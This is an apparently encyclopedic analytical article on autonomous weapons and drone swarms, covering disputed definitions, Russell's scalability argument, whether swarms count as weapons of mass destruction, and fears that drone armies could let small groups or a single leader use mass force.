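# Autonomous drones, mass attacks and the concentration of lethal power in few hands

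## Autonomous drones, and how this fear differs from other worries about AI in war

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have had a few kinds for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Most military drones, or unmanned aircraft, are still remotely piloted, meaning that a person directs their movements and attacks over a communications link. Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, expects better sensors and machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

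Killing on a large scale has so far needed many people, any of whom might refuse, desert, warn someone or do the job badly. Software could remove that need, which raises two fears about autonomous drones. One is that a small group, such as a terrorist cell or a criminal organisation, could carry out an attack on a scale that used to take an army. The other is that a leader could use force against rivals or the population without soldiers who agree to do it. The second case would be a concentration of command, in which one person or a few people can order large-scale force without others' cooperation.

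One fear is that autonomous weapons would make a small, weak group powerful, and the other is that they would remove a check on a leader who is already powerful. A rule that allowed only governments to have these weapons would partly address the fear about small groups but would do little about the fear about leaders. Both fears depend on how much of an attack people still have to carry out themselves.

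### The steps of an attack

A drone attack has five steps. A person or a machine has to find a possible target, identify it, choose it over other candidates, approve the attack, and strike.

In a large armed force, these steps involve many people. Sari describes the procedure in NATO doctrine for attacks planned in advance. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets the staff may consider. Analysts locate and describe candidates and put them on a list, and others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers then assess whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack on it. Planners rank the remaining candidates and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Finally, the attacking unit must confirm that what it has found is the target on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff apply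 similar criteria more quickly and less formally.

Software already does part of this work. Project Maven, a US military programme, detects and tracks objects in video and satellite images, and other programs match a possible target's physical signature against a known type or help to rank targets. Sari finds automated tools at every stage of the process but no system that runs all of it. A weapon that did so seems unrealistic to him for now, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence headquarters and live access to the wider intelligence picture. It would also have to judge how far to trust a source, which current machine learning cannot do reliably.

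This is less reassuring about the two fears than it sounds, because Sari describes an armed force that wants to complete every stage. Much of the labour in those stages exists to make an attack lawful and militarily worthwhile. Someone planning a massacre can skip the legal review and the estimate of civilian harm, so nobody has to automate them.

Weapons differ in which of the five steps they leave to people. With a remotely piloted drone, a person does all five, looking through the aircraft's camera and steering it to the end. With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software does only the last step, steering the drone over the final stretch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, does not count this as an autonomous weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reserves the term for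 weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and excludes those whose autonomy lies only in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. But Sari points out that if a user widens a homing missile's settings so that it may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the missile begins to do some of the selecting.

Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears, then destroy themselves in hitting it. Some send pictures to an operator, who chooses the target. Others, such as the Israeli-made Harpy, attack without an operator approving the specific target. Users launch the Harpy into an area they have defined, where it searches for radars, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile ones, and attacks whatever matches. People choose the category of target in advance, and software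 finds and identifies the particular radar.

A fully autonomous drone that hunted vehicles or people would divide the work in the same way. Its user would know what kind of target it was looking for but, as the ICRC (2026) stresses, could not determine beforehand who or what it would hit, or exactly when and where.

Present practice is much narrower than that. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The paper also describes a drift away from these limits, towards more types of target, more offensive weapons and drone swarms. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another and are not just launched together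 in large numbers, but either a human or the drones themselves may pick the targets.

Military writers describe these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only watch the attack and stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons. "Fire and forget" missiles fall into this category even though nobody controls them after launch, because a person has already chosen their targets.

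US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often claim that it does. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls it a requirement that "doesn't even exist" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The governing directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. On this account, a commander could meet the standard without anyone controlling the weapon by hand.

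### Why "autonomous" is a disputed word

Part of the dispute is over how sophisticated a weapon must be to count as autonomous. The British defence ministry's 2011 definition required a system to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a survey of the definitions, treats as a less realistic standard than the American one. The Pentagon requires only that a weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the full wording, which explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Phalanx gun, which both countries have on their ships, is autonomous under the American definition, but hardly any weapon in service would have met the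 British one in 2011, so the two governments could have given opposite answers when asked whether they owned autonomous weapons.

The verb "select" raises a less obvious difficulty. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to look for a certain type of armoured vehicle, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. Sari asks who selected the target. If selecting includes choosing the category, a human always takes part and no weapon selects entirely by itself. If it means only finding the particular vehicle, the weapon does all of it, but the word then leaves out the human contribution. He would rather examine how the operator and the system divide the work than argue over the verb.

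Groups of targets raise a similar problem. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category covers "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how broad that phrase is. Governments have debated the same point in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. In September 2026 the group's chairman put an interpretation on record, according to a machine-generated UN transcript. He said that a particular formation the attackers have themselves identified is a specific group, so a weapon sent against it falls outside the group's working description of an autonomous weapon. A weapon sent against a class of targets falls within the description if the system determines which objects in that class to attack. He added that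 the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for.

*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, records that delegates argued during a week in September 2025 over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" in the list of functions used to describe an autonomous weapon. If a weapon must perform every listed function by itself to fit the description, each added function excludes some weapons. The draft of that December, CCW GGE on LAWS (2025), includes all three verbs. It also provides that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human operator set its target parameters.

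The ICRC regards landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a mine applies force in response to a sensor and no person chooses the victim. Sari disagrees, arguing that a mine only reacts and makes no comparisons. The US directive excludes mines.

Even with an agreed definition, the facts of particular attacks would be hard to establish. UN investigators attributed a "fire, forget and find" capability to Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions, reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Sari notes that, even taken at face value, their account does not establish that the munition carried out the whole selection process on board. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a drone picked its own victim or its pilot did so a moment earlier.

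### Other worries about AI in war

Most public argument about autonomous weapons does not address how many people an attack requires. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and loss of accountability. The ICRC's 2026 paper cites harm to civilians and combatants, the risk of escalation, and the difficulty of complying with international humanitarian law, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

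All of these can happen in a fully staffed conventional army. A weapon with a crew of dozens may still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The ICRC gives several reasons why such errors are more likely in war than in peacetime, including hacking, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. Unlawful strikes and untraceable responsibility existed before software, and large armies have produced many cases of both. Accidental escalation, in which automated systems on two sides push a crisis further than either government intended, requires two armed forces already facing each other. AI-written target lists, such as those Israel's Habsora system reportedly generated for the bombing of Gaza, by definition require at least one human decision before anyone uses force, and someone must then carry out the strike.

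If a drone worked perfectly, it would never malfunction or mistake its target, could not be deceived, and would do exactly what its commander ordered. Worries about misidentification and unreliability would disappear, and the risk of accidental escalation would probably shrink. But the fears of mass attacks and of lethal power concentrated in few hands would grow, because an accurate and obedient weapon is just what a leader without loyal troops would want, and a small group would want it too. Better engineering therefore addresses one set of worries and may aggravate the other. Unreliable drones are not very reassuring either, at least when an attacker wants to kill whoever is in a crowd and would hardly mind errors that a lawful army would find intolerable.

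One of the usual worries, proliferation, overlaps with the fear about small groups. Resolution 80/57 of the UN General Assembly mentions proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". In November 2026, just after a CCW conference had extended the expert talks for two more years, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported that the UN human rights office had warned of armed groups and criminal organisations gaining access to autonomous weapons that target people. These warnings are about access, while the fear about small groups is more about scale. A militia of five hundred fighters that acquires twenty such weapons has become more dangerous in a familiar way. The fear about small groups is that five people with a very large number of these weapons could do what the militia could not.

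### Two questions that sort the cases

The sorting below is this reference's own and uses two criteria: whether a person chooses each target, and how many people must cooperate for the killing to happen. These criteria separate these cases better than the word "autonomous" does.

| | Many people must cooperate | Few people must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chooses each target** | Massacre by infantry | Nuclear launch order |
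| **No person chooses each target** | Minefield | Autonomous drone force |

In a massacre by infantry, soldiers see the people they shoot. Killing more people in the same time takes more soldiers, and they rely on drivers, guards and officers who pass the orders down. Some may be willing and others frightened, but the plan works only if most of them go along with it.

Nobody chooses the victims of a landmine, which goes off when someone comes near, perhaps years after the war. This is why the ICRC can treat mines as a warning about autonomous weapons, and it describes the humanitarian consequences of mines as unacceptable. But mines do not give anyone much power over a country, because a large minefield takes many people to manufacture, transport and lay, and a dictator cannot send it to another city once it is laid.

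A nuclear launch order is the reverse case. People have carefully chosen the targets beforehand, and in the United States the president alone has the authority to give the order. A small number of crew members still have to carry it out, and many thousands of other people have spent years building and maintaining the weapons. The case shows that very few people can control lethal power even when humans choose every target. Unlike drones, however, nuclear weapons are too indiscriminate to be much use to a ruler who wants to kill his opponents in the capital and go on governing from it.

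The autonomous drone force is the only one of the four without a historical example, and its place in the table is conditional. Few people are needed to give the order, and none of them picks the individual victims. But others have to build, store, move and repair the drones. Whether their cooperation counts as necessary depends on whether they know what the drones are for and whether they could still stop them at the moment of use. A factory worker who assembled a drone two years before a coup, for example, had no chance to refuse to take part.

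A person can approve every attack even when very few people are needed to direct the attacks, a possibility that talk of humans "in the loop" tends to obscure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a force makes a thousand separate attacks. If each one takes a pilot twenty minutes, the attacks require about 333 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for about forty-two people. If software does everything except the approval, and a person takes ten seconds to approve each attack, the work takes less than three hours and one person can do it. Removing that person would save very little more work. A force that kept a person approving every attack would therefore belong in the same category as the nuclear launch order. This calculation leaves out the people who build, move and repair the drones, who might well outnumber the pilots in a real force.

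## The view that autonomous drones would let small groups kill on a mass scale

The best-known version of this fear comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked him to back a campaign against "killer robots", in a letter warning that such machines might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. Russell (2022) thinks the emphasis on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake, because it drew attention away from how autonomous weapons would change the balance of power among states and non-state groups. It also gave governments an easy reply, and American and British delegates at the Geneva talks argued that automated targeting would be more precise and would protect civilians. Russell came to worry instead about how many weapons a few people could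 use at once, which greater precision does not address.

### The scalability argument

Russell borrowed the idea of scalability from computing. In *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on such weapons, he explained that a service is scalable when a thousand times as much hardware lets it do a thousand times as much work. Google answers billions of queries a day by adding computers, without employing billions of people. Russell had already applied the word to weapons in *Robots in war* (2016).

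Rifles do not scale in this way. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and supporting those soldiers takes the military and industrial apparatus of a whole nation-state.

Russell argues that using more autonomous weapons does not require more people, because each drone finds and attacks its targets without an operator. A million drones would need "just a few people to acquire and program them", with no pilots, support personnel or medical corps.

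Autonomy by definition removes the need for pilots, but not for the people who store, move and repair the drones. The claim that a small group could do without those people is a prediction, and it might be wrong even if the targeting software worked perfectly.

The argument also assumes that a small group could get hold of the weapons. Russell expects mass production to make small drones cheap, and on the podcast he called it naive to think that governments could manufacture millions of them and keep them all in the hands of disciplined armies. He pointed out that there are 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands. This is good evidence that mass-produced weapons reach private owners, but weaker evidence that any one group could collect tens of thousands of them, because the rifles are spread among a vast number of owners.

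If the premises hold, a handful of people could kill on a scale that used to require a state, and power would shift towards terrorists, criminal organisations and other non-state groups. Russell compares this effect to that of biological weapons. He says the drones would also suit a repressive government, since nobody can bribe them or plead with them.

Russell's use of the word "scalable" has changed a little. In 2016 he counted nuclear bombs as scalable because bigger ones do more damage. By 2022 he was contrasting them with autonomous weapons, arguing that a drone conflict could grow from ten casualties to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line, whereas the first nuclear explosion would cross one. This later point matters more for governments than for small groups, who would probably not escalate gradually.

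### Counting the people

The argument fits into one line of arithmetic:

people needed = fixed staff + (people per weapon × number of weapons)

Fixed staff are the people an attack needs whatever its size, such as those who plan it, pay for it and set up the software. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a fixed staff of twenty. It compares a force that has one pilot for every drone with one that needs one extra person for every thousand drones.

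| Number of drones | One pilot per drone | One person per thousand drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 people | 20 people |
| 1,000 | 1,020 people | 21 people |
| 10,000 | 10,020 people | 30 people |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 people | 1,020 people |

Autonomy would let a group small enough to meet in one room launch ten thousand drones, an attack that would otherwise take a large military formation. It matters much less in an attack with ten drones, where it replaces only ten people. Russell accepts that the argument doesn't apply to small attacks. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that anyone using only a few dozen drones may as well have human pilots, who would be more effective for the time being. Autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands. An attack with a handful of piloted drones is therefore not an example of what he fears.

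The bottom row supports his claim less well. Even at one person per thousand drones, a million drones would need over a thousand people, who would be hard to recruit in secret. "Just a few people" would be literally true of a million weapons only if each extra person were enough for something like a hundred thousand of them.

The middle term, people per weapon, matters most, and it includes more than pilots. For the large drones that armed forces fly, Russell has heard figures of up to fifteen people per aircraft, including those who launch, maintain and monitor it. At that rate, ten thousand aircraft would take about 150,000 people. Small drones need far fewer, though the number could vary widely. If one person could look after twenty small drones from delivery to launch (again an invented number), ten thousand fully autonomous drones would take 520 people, none of them pilots. That is far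 fewer than 10,020, but any of the 520 could still talk to the police.

Commercial drone displays show how few pilots a large group of drones can need. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone swarms, notes that the chip-maker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He takes this as a sign of how easily drone numbers grow. But these figures leave out the staff on the ground, and drones in a light show do not have to find anything.

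The table also assumes that all the drones fly at the same time. If each pilot flew one attack after another, far fewer pilots would be enough. Some of the apparent saving in people is therefore a saving in time, which matters most to an attacker who needs to finish before anyone can respond.

### The open letter and the film

Russell first put his case to governments at the CCW talks in Geneva in 2015. He told diplomats that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction. He appealed to their self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments alone would move them. By his own account, this made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and the British.

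Russell cites biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these would become cheap, widespread weapons of extermination, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced them unilaterally, convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure. Russell argues that the US government has therefore already accepted the reasoning he applies to drones. But armed forces gave up biological and chemical weapons partly because they did not find them very useful and feared harming their own side, as Kallenborn remarked on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The parallel is imperfect because few generals would raise those objections to drones.

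In July 2015 Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 from others. Russell later put the totals at 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others. An early copy from the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

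The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It predicted that if any major power pressed ahead with developing them, an arms race would follow and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Because the weapons need no costly or rare materials, the letter argued, all significant military powers would mass-produce them, and they would soon reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

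The letter compares autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs because they will be everywhere, but it doesn't discuss how many people it takes to use them. Russell added that point six months later, in his 2016 article, where he wrote that autonomous weapons differ from Kalashnikovs because nobody has to carry them. The fear about small groups depends on the weapons being both easy to get and usable without many people.

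The number of signatures is evidence that AI researchers disliked the idea of such weapons and thought them technically feasible within years. It is not much evidence about what terrorists could acquire or organise, because those researchers had no special knowledge of that. Even so, the language of mass destruction was in use by the week after the letter, when Scientific American published Peter Asaro's essay *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

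Russell came to think letters and presentations were not enough. He told Crowder that a senior Pentagon official had assured him autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never been worried about that, and he decided a film would make his real concern clear. He wrote a one-page outline, which a production company turned into a script that kept little of the original. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

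*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone to an applauding audience and promotes it for selective mass attacks. The other follows a series of atrocities, including attacks on members of the US Congress and on university students in several countries. The drones are computer-generated. The executive's claim that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city was written for the film and is not an actual estimate.

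Russell said the film's makers wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". He compared this to a loop in a computer program, which can run a billion times as easily as once. When a machine decides to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want." The film conveys the scale of the killing well but is less clear about how many people are responsible, which the argument depends on. The attacks are unattributed, so a viewer cannot tell whether a few extremists or a well-staffed intelligence service carried them out.

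Russell showed the film at the CCW meeting in November 2017. It had more than 70 million views on social media by the end of 2018, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020). Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch in it was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, disputed the scenario. Russell and three co-authors answered him, and he replied in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

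### Whether a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Russell considers it obvious that any weapon that let one person kill a million others by entering a single command would be a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn argues the point more carefully in a 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre, and he applies the label to fewer weapons.

Kallenborn first looked at existing definitions of weapons of mass destruction but found them of little help. A survey by another scholar, Seth Carus, had found twenty in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, and so cannot settle whether a new type belongs. Others define the weapons by their effects, which would include very large conventional bombs and even the airliners used on 11 September 2001. Kallenborn therefore asked why governments set these weapons apart. He found three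 reasons: they can do far more harm than others, they raise special moral concerns because their users cannot spare civilians, and they harm people by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

Drone swarms do not meet the last criterion, since they carry ordinary arms. They do meet the criterion of harm, because a large enough swarm could exceed whatever number of deaths a definition requires. Kallenborn nevertheless rates swarms as less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. A companion article, *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020), places them alongside chemical weapons, some biological ones and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons, well below bombs that destroy cities.

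The criterion of harm is too broad on its own, because enough rifles would also exceed any threshold. Russell's observation that each rifle needs a soldier rules them out. Kallenborn makes a similar point when he argues that one operator for each attack drone would be infeasible in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands.

On the moral criterion, Kallenborn sees no difference between a swarm whose targeting people control and any other long-range weapon. A swarm that moves and selects targets by itself is different, because current software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. The software would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle, then a farmer with a rifle from a soldier, then a healthy soldier from a wounded one whom the law protects. Mobility increases the risk to civilians, because a weapon that moves may enter a town, while an automated gun fixed in a border zone without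 civilians can do them little harm. Coordination adds another risk, because a drone that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one may pass the error on to all the others.

Kallenborn applies the label only to what he calls armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, a category that does not cover everything Russell fears. If one person approved each of a thousand attacks after a few seconds' thought, very few people would be killing on a large scale, but the label might not apply because a human had controlled the targeting. Kallenborn may use the phrase "meaningful control" to address such cases, but he does not say how much control would count as meaningful.

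The two men's accounts of the danger also seem to conflict. Russell fears weapons selective enough to kill the members of one ethnic group, while Kallenborn fears weapons that cannot discriminate. Both could be right, because software might recognise a visible trait and still be unable to judge whether someone is a lawful target. Kallenborn himself warns that the most brutal states might want such swarms for genocide. But his moral criterion depends on the present limits of software, which he allows future systems might overcome. Better software would then weaken the case for the label while making the weapon more useful to someone planning a massacre.

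#### What the label would change

Two treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and outer space without precisely defining the term, so both treaties would cover these swarms if governments agreed to classify them as such weapons. Kallenborn would also extend to swarms UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. This is his most relevant proposal for small groups. Otherwise the label would mostly affect governments, since US terrorism law, as he described it on the Future of Life Institute podcast, already uses a much broader definition that includes explosives.

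Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer and member of a UN advisory body on AI, argues in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* that a mass attack on civilians by a drone swarm would be a crime against humanity even in peacetime, when international humanitarian law does not apply. She concedes that the label would not immediately restrict anything by itself and expects it to work mainly through stigma.

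Critics object that the term "weapon of mass destruction" is too vague to be worth extending. They say it groups nuclear bombs with chemical weapons that kill far fewer people, and that the Bush administration's use of it before the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how politicians could exploit the confusion. Kallenborn grants that the term is vague but argues that the alternatives are worse, because a list such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" also groups unlike weapons and gives no reason for adding a new one or leaving it out. He also doubts that the label inflates public fear. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, and 63 per cent did if the government used chemical weapons on its people, though the question named chemical weapons specifically.

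This is a fair defence of having such a category, but it is less helpful in deciding when a swarm belongs in it. Kallenborn uses a working baseline of 1,000 armed drones, which he admits is arbitrary, and he expects that a treaty limit at that number would tempt someone to build a swarm of 999. Viveros Álvarez also accepts that there is no agreed threshold of destruction. This vagueness would be tolerable in a political declaration but awkward in a treaty that inspectors had to enforce.

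### Who would gain

States have wanted weapons of mass destruction mainly for mass killing and deterrence. Kallenborn considers drone swarms poor deterrents. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes that the threatened attack would succeed, and too many defences against swarms exist for a government to rely on them as it relies on nuclear weapons. He nevertheless expects swarms to be highly effective at causing mass casualties, especially among civilians. They might therefore be of little use to a state that wants to deter attack but still suit a group that wants to kill, because the group doesn't need to convince anyone beforehand that its attack would succeed.

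Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that indiscriminate attacks demand much less autonomy than military use. In Ukraine, most small attack drones still have human pilots, and software takes over only for the last part of the flight. Choussat attributes this to the difficulty of the battlefield, where a drone has to tell enemy troops from its own side and see through camouflage and decoys. Someone who wants to massacre civilians doesn't need a drone that can do either. Choussat therefore concludes that the slow progress of autonomous weapons at the front is a poor guide to when this danger will arrive.

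The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is based on what the task requires rather than on any case of someone having done it. It also covers only indiscriminate killing, the crudest form of attack that people fear. To kill chosen individuals or one ethnic group, as in *Slaughterbots*, a drone would again have to distinguish between people, though by different criteria from a soldier's.

Choussat thinks the greatest gains from fully autonomous drones would go to rogue states that want a non-nuclear way to threaten stronger powers, rather than to terrorists. He expects the United States and China to acquire the drones first but to gain only marginally, since they already have nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces. He disagrees with Kallenborn about rogue states because he regards swarms as a usable deterrent, more controllable than biological weapons and more credible than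 chemical weapons as a threat to a whole city. They differ partly because Kallenborn mainly compares swarms with nuclear weapons and Choussat with the other alternatives to nuclear weapons, but also because Choussat has much less faith in the defences.

He makes a weaker claim about terrorist groups, which is that they might be able to build or acquire large numbers of drones, perhaps with a state's help. If a state has to supply the weapons, the small group is less independent than Russell's argument suggests, and the state has its own reasons to hold back. In 2020 Kallenborn expected that in the near term only states with advanced armed forces would develop swarms of any real sophistication, and that non-state groups would be able to get basic ones later. When he repeated the doubt on the podcast a year later, Russell replied that he was talking about small, simple drones, not tanks and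 artillery. Russell said terrorists had struggled with chemical and biological weapons partly because no companies make and sell them, while several companies already sell autonomous weapons.

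## The view that a drone army would free a leader from needing soldiers

Russell's remark that nobody can bribe autonomous weapons or plead with them also applies when the people controlling the weapons already have power. A president or general has little trouble getting weapons, so doubts about whether terrorists could acquire enough drones are not relevant here. Such a leader may, however, lack enough people willing to use force against their own country.

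### The argument step by step

1. A ruler can use force on a large scale only if many other people carry it out.
2. Those people can refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order.
3. Autonomous weapons could replace most of those people and would obey whoever controls them.
4. A ruler with enough of these weapons would therefore escape a check on power that even dictators face today.

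Few people would dispute step 1. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and a wider workforce. This dependence naturally spreads power through a society.

Step 2 only has to be true some of the time. A ruler who thinks there is a one in five chance that the troops will side with the crowd may keep them in barracks, because the ruler could lose everything if a crackdown fails.

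Step 3 claims both that the weapons could do a soldier's work and that they would do it for the ruler. A capable weapon might still refuse an unlawful order if its makers had trained it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect some pressure for military systems to follow the law. So step 3 depends partly on a decision by the people who design and buy the weapons about whose orders count.

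Step 4 removes one check on a leader but leaves others, such as courts, elections and the need for money. Requiring human approval for attacks would not by itself restore the lost check, since one loyal aide could approve thousands of them.

### Too few "fingers on the button"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that an autocracy that relied on AI would not have those limits.

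He thinks the use of AI to seize or hold power is probably a much greater worry than its use by small groups to cause destruction. A small group can do great harm wherever attacking is much easier than defending. Seizing power, however, requires becoming strong enough to overcome everyone else, so he expects that danger to come from those who are already powerful or closest to the technology.

Amodei has in mind technology far beyond the small, simple drones that worry Russell. He defines "powerful AI" as a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. A swarm of millions or billions of drones, steered by such systems and coordinated by an even stronger one, might be an unbeatable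 army. It might also suppress dissent by following every citizen around.

To clear a square of protesters, a ruler needs only enough drones for that square and for people to believe that more would come. The argument therefore doesn't depend on having enough drones to follow every citizen, which in a country of 300 million people would take at least 300 million, plus spares to replace those out of action.

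Amodei's main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports that he made the point again that March, contrasting the drones with soldiers, who can question or refuse unlawful commands.

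The figure of ten million drones is an illustration, not an estimate of what any country could field. A ruler with that many would still depend on people, though much less at the moment when force is used. At the invented rate used earlier, one person to look after each thousand drones, ten million would need a staff of 10,000. They could refuse to work too, but nobody would be asking them to shoot anyone, and a drone already in the air would not stop because its mechanic had walked out.

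Amodei presents all this as a possibility. He writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate certainty "or even likelihood".

### Whom Amodei worries about

Amodei considers autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI strategic advice as a group and ranks their possible abusers. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI and already combines autocratic government with high-tech surveillance.

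Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI industries next. They normally have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, and he mentions the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the American army's role in domestic law enforcement. He fears that a government could get round such safeguards with tools that need very few operators, and he thinks some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres but don't develop leading AI models themselves rank lower, and he includes them because their governments could seize the datacentres.

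Amodei lists AI companies last and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. They have the datacentres, the models and the expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal for a company to build, or at least very suspicious. His example of what a company could still do, brainwashing its users, does not involve drones. He does suggest that companies might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private.

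A ranking for weapons alone might differ. A government that seized a datacentre could run surveillance software on it straight away, but it would still have to make or buy drones. An elected president who commands a large and increasingly automated army is much closer to having the drone army the argument describes.

Amodei has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends. Denying China advanced chips and supplying democracies with AI for their defence would probably both help his company, Anthropic, which provides AI to the American defence and intelligence agencies. But his warning about AI companies runs against that interest, and Business Today reports that Anthropic has refused to let its models run fully autonomous lethal weapons. Readers can also judge his premises without relying on his word, since Forethought's researchers published much the same argument nine months earlier.

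### Nuclear deterrence, counter-drones and democratic armies

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a state that tried to conquer others with drones, because powerful AI might find ways to undermine a nuclear force or influence the people who run it. Even if the force remained intact, an attacker might bet that the defender wouldn't use it. He thinks governments could come to see a drone swarm as worse than a conventional attack but less severe than a nuclear one, so it would be unclear whether anyone would respond with nuclear weapons. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to respond. He grants that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

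These arguments concern conquest from abroad. Nuclear deterrence does not protect citizens whose own government turns drones on them, because no government can credibly threaten its own capital with a nuclear strike. The objection therefore does not answer the fear that a drone army would free a leader from needing soldiers, even if Amodei is wrong about what AI could do to nuclear forces.

Another possible objection is that drones can stop drones. Amodei replies that the defenders would need AI about as good as the attacker's, so the outcome would depend on the balance of power in AI. He worries that such a balance might not last, because each generation of AI can help build the next, and whoever is ahead might extend their lead. Even if the balance between states lasted, each state could still repress its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and those people would have no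 powerful AI of their own to resist with.

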